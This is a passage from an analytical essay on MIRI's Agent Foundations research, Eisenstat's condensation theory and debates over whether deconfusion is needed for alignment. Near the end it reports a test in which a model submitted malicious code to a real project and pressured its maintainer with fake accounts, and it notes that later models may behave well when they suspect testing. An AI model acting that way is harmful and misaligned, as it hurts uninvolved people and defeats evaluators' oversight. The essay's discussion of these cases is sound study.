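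MIRI receives half of Eisenstat's grant on the programme's behalf, and another charity receives the rest. This partly reverses MIRI's 2024 decision not to handle donations for the whole Agent Foundations team. Soares and Bourgon were two of the six evaluators on the panel's main track, which recommended $251,000 of the grant. The fund does not publish individual votes, and it tries to support projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the list does not show whether either of them backed Eisenstat.

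No grant in the 2025 round is in Scott Garrabrant's name.

Demski took longer to find funding. In late 2024 he offered to supervise volunteers at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and noted in *Seeking Collaborators* that nobody was paying him for it. In 2025 he obtained grants and donations that covered that year and the next. He is now a research scientist at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), according to his MATS mentor page, *Abram Demski*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for AFFINE in 2025.

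He has kept his promise to work in the open. His January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* mentions two papers, a series of recorded research meetings, and a month in which he posted daily. Two of his four volunteers co-authored the first paper, *Understanding Trust*.

Both papers are about when an agent should let itself, or a successor, act without supervision. In the first, certain actions change the agent, and the agent knows exactly what they will do. Real systems have no separate list of such actions. For example, a program may crash itself by filling up a disk, an action that was not intended to change the program. *Communication & Trust*, the second paper, has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski called this an incremental improvement, though it does bring the mathematics closer to Emmy, the imaginary agent who is not separate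 from her world.

According to MATS, he next wants to model human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second. He thinks experiments alone cannot settle this, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that has held in every test so far, often on purpose.

### Condensation

Demski wrote in January 2026 that most of his hope came from a paper by Eisenstat, *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025). The paper addresses an old puzzle about how a mind divides the world into concepts. *A summary of Condensation* (2026) points out that the division often seems arbitrary, because it depends on the details of the system making it. If so, people might never be able to translate an AI system's concepts into their own.

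Eisenstat starts from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which is about storing data in as little space as possible. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, gives the example of Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most are starlings, she can save ink by naming only the other birds. A computer can compress the diary much further, but a file compressed as far as possible is an unreadable jumble, and a reader usually has to unpack all of it to look up a single Tuesday.

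Eisenstat asks instead how to store data so that people can answer particular questions by reading as little as possible. Demski describes an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. Guests ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total text fetched.

Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population growth, and both answers use differential equations. If each notebook explains differential equations separately, a guest who asks both questions makes the clerk carry the explanation twice. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both questions, avoids this. Since carrying more is penalized, the clerk benefits from discovering that the two subjects have something in common.

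The formal definition measures text in bits. Write H(X) for the entropy of X, which is the average number of bits it takes to record X. Let Y_A be the notebook whose tags are the set of questions A. When a guest asks a set of questions B, the cost is

Σ H(Y_A | all notebooks with the tags in A and more),

where the sum covers every A that has at least one question in common with B. The bar means "given". A notebook need not repeat what is in the more general ones, because the clerk always fetches those as well.

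The amount of information read from the notebooks to answer the questions in B is never less than the entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every B, Eisenstat calls the set of notebooks a perfect condensation. Each notebook's contents and tags together are then a concept.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each equally likely to be either of the topic's two words: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Recording the topic takes 1 bit, and recording each word once the topic is known takes 1 more, for a total of 4 bits. The table shows how many bits it takes to answer some questions under three ways of storing this information.

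| Question | Bits in the answer | Every word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the middle filing is perfect, and no very different filing could do as well. Anyone who looks up word 1 has to learn the topic, and so does anyone who looks up word 2. If they learn it from different notebooks, a guest who asks about both words has to read it twice. So the topic has to be in a notebook tagged with both words and, by the same reasoning, with the third.

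Eisenstat proved more generally that if two people each find a nearly perfect condensation of the same data, their concepts approximately correspond, so each can translate the other's. They may divide the information somewhat differently between general and specific notebooks, but the information filed at or above any level will match. This gives a definite answer, under stated conditions, to the vague question of whether different minds must share concepts.

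### What condensation leaves open

The conditions are hard to meet, because some data have no good condensation. Demski attributes this to a quantity called interaction information, which can be negative. In a standard example, there are two coins and three questions: whether the first shows heads, whether the second does, and whether the two match. Any two answers determine the third, so the three together contain only 2 bits. But no single answer gives information about another, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook, and a guest who asks all three questions has to read 3 bits. Putting both coins in one notebook would reduce that to 2 bits, but someone with a single question would then have to read 2 bits instead of 1.

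Demski also thinks condensation is a poor model of thinking. Like many ideal theories of reasoning, it ignores how much computation is required. It also assumes that guests ask several questions at once, which he finds hard to justify except by the results it leads to. If guests asked only one question each, the clerk could write out each answer separately and would have no reason to look for anything the answers have in common.

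Kirchner, who was not involved in the original work, wanted to know whether the definition was useful for a real neural network. The paper gave no method for finding good concepts, so he took candidates from language models and used Eisenstat's cost to compare them. Some came from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Others came from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and the rest were random.

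On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But the older method did better on a task where the model had to recognise a repeated word from a list of fifty.

Kirchner's explanation is that the autoencoder used its features on single words. Each test allowed only four yes-or-no features. A feature that means "the word is *gym*" is on about 2% of the time and carries about 0.14 bits. Each of the older method's features covered about a fifth of the list, so it could carry up to about 0.72 bits. Researchers had already noticed that autoencoders tend to split one concept across many features, and Eisenstat's cost measures the resulting loss.

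This is a very small example of the kind of use that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had looked for in MIRI's papers in 2016. Kirchner said that he had not tested Eisenstat's theorem. Someone could test it by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they learn the same concepts.

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) is mostly about when the theorem applies. He gives a looser definition, "almost perfect condensation", which requires, among other things, that people can work out each concept from any sufficiently large share of the observations that bear on it. In his example, someone draws dice from a bag in which each die has its own bias, and each observation is the sum of two dice. People who see different samples of these sums can work out the same biases, so the biases are concepts they will share.

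He admits that the example is artificial and that his definition contains many somewhat arbitrary choices. The definition also has trouble with ordinary scenes, such as a picture of a tree, which contains facts about the whole tree and facts about each branch. These two kinds of fact stay separate if the tree is much larger than its branches, because an observer can work out the tree's shape without looking closely at any one branch. They become mixed if the sizes are similar.

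In another of Eisenstat's examples, a point moves one step up or down at each tick. One person might describe its path by its height at the halfway mark, then at the quarter marks, and so on, while another might choose different marks. Their concepts do not match one to one, but a few of the second person's heights almost determine any one of the first person's. Eisenstat suspects that such looser relations are common and still worth having, and he wants a theorem that covers them.

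### Proofs and definitions

While Eisenstat was looking for better definitions, AI systems were settling major open problems in mathematics. One of MIRI's 2026 memos is about an internal OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model showed that some arrangements exceed it.

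Erdős had made clear what would count as an answer. Deconfusion usually begins before anyone can state the problem that clearly. In 2015, nobody could have asked an AI system to prove that logical inductors exist, because nobody had defined them. Once Garrabrant and his colleagues had the definition, their existence proof was ordinary mathematics.

AFFINE, which held a month-long seminar for thirty people in 2026, builds its teaching on this difference. It expects AI to keep improving fastest at "in-frame" research, where the terms are settled and a developer can easily tell good work from bad and reward it in training. It thinks AI will be less reliable at finding the terms, so people who can find the right questions will become the bottleneck. It therefore told the seminar's participants not to attempt anything they could make much progress on in a month.

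This forecast has a sound basis, since a computer can check a proof in seconds but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a definition was worth making. Still, AFFINE trains people in the skill it expects to stay scarce, and the systems it is making predictions about were improving very quickly. In its own account, AFFINE describes Fable, an Anthropic model, as a large improvement in technical mathematics over Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski had only recently found good enough for his research.

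Demski described that experience in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026). He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He then read the English version as he would read any mathematics paper. Several times he found large gaps between its claims and what Lean had verified.

Like Haskell's type checker, Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what the researcher intended. Suppose a theorem states that every agent of a certain kind keeps its safety rules when it rewrites itself. If the definition is so strict that no such agent can exist, the theorem is true and Lean will accept its proof, but the theorem is useless. Someone who understands the definition's purpose has to notice the problem.

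Demski was not sure that working this way was faster. It drew his attention towards intuitions and away from the mathematics, and he did not know how soon he would have reached similar results alone. But he felt that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point", after which he could simply keep making progress.

Proving statements is a different task from finding concepts, but progress on proofs can speed up the search for concepts. A researcher who can get a proof or a counterexample in an afternoon can try many definitions and drop the unproductive ones. Kirchner's experiments benefited in a similar way, since Claude wrote most of his code. Some of Eisenstat's questions, such as the one about the moving point, are already close to something he could hand to an AI system, but others are not, including his search for a condition loose enough to fit interesting data and strict enough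 to make people's concepts agree.

An AI system may well propose such a condition, or even a definition of agency. AFFINE also worries that people find it very hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. Researchers would then be in the same position as Open Philanthropy with MIRI in 2016, trying to decide whether an idea they had not thought of was deep or merely elegant.

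## Whether the retreat counts against the argument

MIRI's 2018 strategy depended on three claims: that nobody can align AI reliably without deconfusion (necessity), that people can achieve enough of it before AGI arrives (timing), and that MIRI is well placed to do the work (fit). MIRI later gave up the strategy without saying which of these claims it had stopped believing. The table shows what its leaders and staff wrote at four turning points.

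| Year | Necessity | Timing | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Better concepts have to come first | "Very possible" that MIRI will finish before AGI | MIRI is well placed and should do only research |
| 2020 | No change announced | The 2017 programme is going too slowly | Poor execution may be part of the reason |
| 2022 | How to aim optimization is still a central problem | No known line of research is likely to finish | Hundreds of people should try, and MIRI's leaders may not be the best ones |
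| 2024 | A halt should last until understanding has improved drastically | Success is very unlikely without a halt | Soares and Yudkowsky think people should become smarter before they try |

### What MIRI stopped believing

Most of the changes are in the last two columns, which suggests that MIRI gave up its claims about timing and fit but kept its claim about necessity. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time unless governments gave researchers longer. The main reason he gave for the bad outlook was that people understood far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they would probably need to. He thought most of the field was either working on other topics or assuming the central difficulties away.

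But the claim MIRI kept is looser than the one it made in 2018. Soares had named the concepts people needed to clear up, "optimization" and "aiming", and expected any AGI built like the systems of that time to be too opaque to align. By late 2021 MIRI was paying for stories to train ordinary language models on, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer cared which method worked. The 2024 update makes ending a halt depend on drastically better knowledge of the "relevant phenomena". Researchers could meet that condition by learning how neural networks work, without settling what optimization is.

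MIRI also had a practical reason to keep the necessity claim. A campaign to stop AI development depends on the premise that nobody yet understands AI well enough to go ahead, so dropping the claim would have meant giving up MIRI's new strategy as well as its old one. That MIRI kept the claim after the retreat is therefore weak evidence that its leaders tested it and found it sound.

### What one failure can show

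An example with invented numbers shows how much the failure of the 2017 programme should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 2017 a donor thinks three possibilities are equally likely: people need deconfusion and can finish it in time, they need it but cannot finish it in time, or they do not need it.

The donor then estimates how likely the programme was to fail in each case. If people could finish in time, the donor says 50%, because ambitious research often fails. If they could not, the donor says 95%. If people do not need deconfusion, the donor says 90%, because the transparent methods that MIRI wanted might still exist, but the donor doubts that MIRI would have found them.

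Bayes's rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis H:

P(H | failure) = P(H) × P(failure | H) / P(failure).

Here P(failure) is the average of the three estimates, about 0.78.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, and feasible in time | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Needed, but not feasible in time | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Not needed | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

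The probability that people need deconfusion falls only from 67% to 62%, but the probability that they can finish it in time, if they do need it, falls from 50% to 34%. The donor should therefore become much less hopeful about the strategy but hardly change their mind about whether deconfusion is needed, which is roughly what MIRI's leaders did.

The result depends on how far the three estimates differ. The donor might think that if alignment is easy enough to manage without better concepts, those concepts are probably easy to find too. If the donor therefore lowers the last estimate from 90% to 50%, the failure raises the probability of necessity to 74%. The failure would count heavily against necessity only if MIRI had been much more likely to succeed if its results were needed than if they were not. It is hard to see why that would be so, since needing a solution does not make a problem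 easier.

Doubts about MIRI itself make the failure less informative. Christiano thought MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. A donor who agrees might put MIRI's chance of failure at 90% even if people could finish deconfusion in time. The failure would then leave the three hypotheses almost as evenly balanced as before. This is why it matters that Soares could not say whether execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory caused the failure.

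Starting opinions matter more than any of this. Someone who was 80% sure in 2017 that people did not need deconfusion, and divided the remaining 20% equally, would be 83% sure after the programme failed. People who disagreed before it began about whether deconfusion was necessary would have no reason to agree now.

The closure of the Agent Foundations team in 2024 adds little evidence for or against the argument, because it followed from a forecast by Soares and Yudkowsky rather than from a failed experiment.

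### Whether enough people have tried

One reader of the 2024 update thought MIRI had given up too early. The reader thought people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

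The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein published it. When everyone in a field holds the same wrong assumption, progress can look impossible until somebody drops it.

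This argument concerns how the donor should count failures. Suppose ten programmes had failed independently, each with the chances in the table. The probability that people need deconfusion and can finish it in time would fall to about 0.1%, though the probability that they need it would still be 63%. If all ten failed because of one shared mistake, the donor would learn little more from them than from a single failure.

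The reader also argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did for Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Soares had described insights that have to come in a certain order, and the two pictures give very different forecasts. In 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. If a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening in any year, whatever came before, the chance of one within nine years is

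1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%.

If success instead takes ten insights, one after another, at two years each, nobody can finish in nine years. These numbers are also invented, but they show why someone with the same forecast for AGI might still choose to work on theory.

The historical examples were less sudden than they looked. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Einstein could build on Maxwell's equations and on decades of experiments that had failed to detect the ether. The reader partly allowed for this by saying that most people see such work as "some weird thing over there" until its author can explain it. That makes it as hard for a funder to count on a breakthrough as it is to rule one out.

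Some researchers still bet on theory even if AGI is close. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on research into how minds form abstractions, says they will work mostly on foundations until very late. It argues that trial and error usually works badly unless a theory has already narrowed the search. AI systems could do part of the work, but people would still have to understand enough to tell real progress from "slop". These researchers check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems, so they can find mistakes without an AGI.

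Another reader of MIRI's update suggested that the field try a training programme about as long as a university degree before "throwing up our hands". A bachelor's degree takes three or four years and a master's often two more, while AFFINE's seminar lasted a month.

Others feared that the retreat would discourage people from technical research. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* predicted that it would do so while gaining MIRI little political influence. Someone answered a similar complaint by saying that people should do what they think will work rather than keep up a hopeless effort to trick others into trying. That is right as a matter of honesty, but if potential researchers stay away because MIRI expects them to fail, the lack of progress afterwards will seem to confirm MIRI's forecast whether or not it was correct.

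### Wei Dai on overconfidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI, had argued with its leaders about strategy since 2004. His main objection was that they were overconfident about how quickly they could solve both AI and alignment. In the discussion of the 2024 update, he wrote that MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He doubted that anyone could be so certain of this so far in advance.

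Dai was hardly an optimist. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through a failure of alignment at about 50%. Even if alignment succeeded, he saw about a 50% chance of losing it in some other way. Together these come to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%,

and he thought such odds were more than enough to justify something like a pause. MIRI's new policy therefore does not require MIRI's degree of certainty.

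In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai criticized a plan he attributed to MIRI in about 2013, to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He argued that the plan was bad even if nobody knew then how hard alignment would be. A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem, so a careful team would never be confident enough to launch the system, and launching it anyway would be reckless. He also objected that the plan relied on the team's own untested theory of ethics, would have given a few people enormous power without the public's consent, and encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

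Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to raise many more exceptionally intelligent people, who could work on the problem as adults. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them would probably speed up both. He also understood MIRI to be arguing that its plan was very bad but better than every other plan. If so, listing the plan's faults does not refute MIRI's argument.

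Participants also disputed whether Dai had described the plan correctly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered the strategy as making technical progress, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly, but he conceded that the secret research may have been an attempt to build an aligned system. Another participant quoted a video from 2011 or earlier in which Yudkowsky said of building Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

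Habryka also defended MIRI against the charge of overconfidence. He quoted an old passage, preserved in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he did not have strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people. Yudkowsky added that he might "switch jobs" if he found a better way to enhance them. Habryka saw MIRI's decision to abandon its secret research as a kind of success. Carl Shulman had predicted years earlier that a small team with high standards would be able to stop when it could not show that a design was safe.

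MIRI's record supports Dai only in part. Soares was not confident of success overall in 2014, when he gave just a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Putting most of an organisation's effort into an unlikely plan is also reasonable if the alternatives look worse. But in 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would finish in time, and by 2020 he had lost hope in its main programme. People who misjudged how fast their own research would go may also misjudge other people's research, and the necessity claim is partly a judgement about what other researchers can achieve without better concepts.

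Dai's point about hidden problems supports the argument for deconfusion. If a capable team can easily miss a fatal flaw, people need a better understanding before they build a superintelligence. They also need many outsiders to check that understanding, which MIRI's secrecy prevented for most of its work after 2018.

### Research for after a halt

If people need better concepts, the point of a halt is to give researchers time to find them. For this reason, one reader questioned MIRI's decision not to sponsor the Agent Foundations team. The reader added that even if people with enhanced intelligence solved alignment, as Soares and Yudkowsky hoped, they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

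Another reader proposed judging a strategy by a simple product:

length of the delay × rate of alignment insights.

By this measure, a 20-year halt with one insight a year is worth as much as a 10-year halt with two a year. A halt of any length is worth nothing if nobody learns anything useful during it.

Bensinger answered that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in this team, not that they objected to such research in general. He sorted projects into four kinds, by whether they were alignment work and whether they would be valuable without a pause or only with one. He wrote that MIRI would consider all four kinds if a project was promising and either suited MIRI or seemed unlikely to happen elsewhere. He gave no examples, and another reader asked what sort of alignment work he had in mind.

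MIRI's position is consistent if its leaders thought the team was studying the wrong concepts, or that enhanced researchers would quickly redo the work. But on either view, they no longer thought ten years of Agent Foundations had produced a line of research worth continuing during a halt. This goes further than the official explanation, which was that there was too little time. A halt would remove the deadline, so the deadline alone cannot explain why MIRI would not help keep the research going until a halt began.

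MIRI may also have had practical reasons for retreating, so the retreat is better evidence about its confidence in one agenda than about whether AI needs some form of deconfusion.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, doubt that any evidence could change MIRI's mind. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They have an interest in the outcome, since they say critics accuse their company of doing work that endangers the world.

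Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a friendly chatbot reveals little about its real aims, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They consider MIRI's theory unfalsifiable in practice if it makes testable predictions only about superintelligence and not about the systems that come before it.

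They also reject the comparison with evolution that Soares used in 2018. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. They think a person's upbringing is a closer parallel. A child raised among people who all consider it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree with them. This weakens one of Soares's reasons for expecting trained systems to have unintended aims, though parents and teachers also sometimes get unintended results.

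Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who answered donors in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, wrote that MIRI's predictions were coming true, and mentioned deception, hacking, and systems that pursue a flawed stand-in for the intended goal. He also repeated Yudkowsky's comparison to the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will beat a human opponent even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison explains how a forecast can be confident about an outcome but vague about the steps leading to it. But Stockfish's programmers made it to win against an opponent, and MIRI's critics deny that AI systems will be opponents at all.

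Someone in the same discussion quoted Clara Collier, who had reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine and complained that AI had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. Sabien replied that the core argument had never depended on whether AGI would come from hand-written rules or from neural networks. He thought alignment would be hard even if people thoroughly understood the machine's parts, and harder with neural networks, which nobody designs in detail.

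This reply also means that MIRI cannot count the recent examples of deception as strong support for the argument. If the argument does not depend on how AI systems work, then the behaviour of current systems, good or bad, is only weak evidence about whether it is correct.

The critics face a similar difficulty. They expect developers to keep finding and correcting faults as AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky expects this to work until a system is strong enough to resist correction. Both sides expect nearly the same results from systems too weak to resist, so experience with those systems cannot easily show who is right. A claim that cannot yet be tested may still be true, but it is a poor basis for near-certainty, so the charge counts most against MIRI's level of confidence.

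One reader of the 2024 update suggested that if real progress in alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI expects, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects and give more weight to the organisations that judged the difficulty correctly. This would work only if people could recognise real progress, and Dai worried that most could not tell it from fake progress.

### Evidence from current systems

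The best evidence against the necessity claim is that developers have made AI systems much better behaved without deconfusion. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and corrected the faults in later versions, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

GPT-1, from 2018, mostly continued the text a user gave it. Developers later asked people to compare answers and trained models to give the kind people preferred, a method Christiano helped develop. Such models now handle requests every day that nobody included in their training. Dewey thought in 2017 that learning from people was more promising than MIRI's theory, and he was right about the systems that exist so far.

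MIRI's claim, however, is mainly about systems that people can no longer correct. Barnett and colleagues answer that developers will not jump from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can resist control in some situations but not others, and developers can still learn from what goes wrong.

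An incident in 2026 gives some idea of what developers might learn. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. For example, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

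The institute reported no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when the institute asked it separately, that attacking would be harmful.

In his reply to Dewey's review, Christiano had argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would disapprove of serious harm. Mythos 5 often had that understanding and attacked anyway. This supports Soares's view that developers also face a problem of aiming, which is to get a system to act on what it knows. But newer Claude models attacked less, as Barnett and colleagues would expect if developers had found and corrected a fault. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may partly have learned to behave well when they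 suspect a test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are currently safe enough. It considers severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, the details of Anthropic's training, and direct assessment of the models. This is the kind of practical evidence that Christiano hoped developers could rely on. The report also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Soares's "sharp left turn" is a particularly dangerous version of this.

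METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but removed nothing.

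METR found that the risk was low because the systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That finding fits whether or not the necessity claim is true, since such systems are safe even if their makers don't understand them. It would have been evidence against the claim if METR had found that the risk was low because alignment training had worked.

Limited capabilities may not protect people for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI systems begin to speed up their own development, developers may have much less time in the middle stage where Barnett and colleagues expect them to learn.

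Researchers can learn something about neural networks without the kind of concepts MIRI sought, which bears on how much understanding safety requires. They can already pick out some of the features in a network's internal activity. One that Kirchner tested, for example, responded to the opening words of children's stories, and nobody had to settle what "optimization" means to find it.

MIRI could reply that such findings will not make anyone safe until researchers know what to look for. Someone could trace every calculation in a network and still not know which of them amount to pursuing a goal.

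Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more than a partial understanding. On their book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they complain that nobody has a safety manual based on a comprehensive understanding of an AI system's internals. They consider AI developers far less competent than the people who ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant, who failed to prevent its explosion.

Chernobyl shows that a good theory does not prevent every disaster, but it does not show how complete a theory has to be. Aircraft designers have no complete theory of turbulence, yet they build safe aircraft because they can test a wing under greater loads than it will meet in flight. AI developers can also test a system under unusual conditions, but they have no comparable test for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating.
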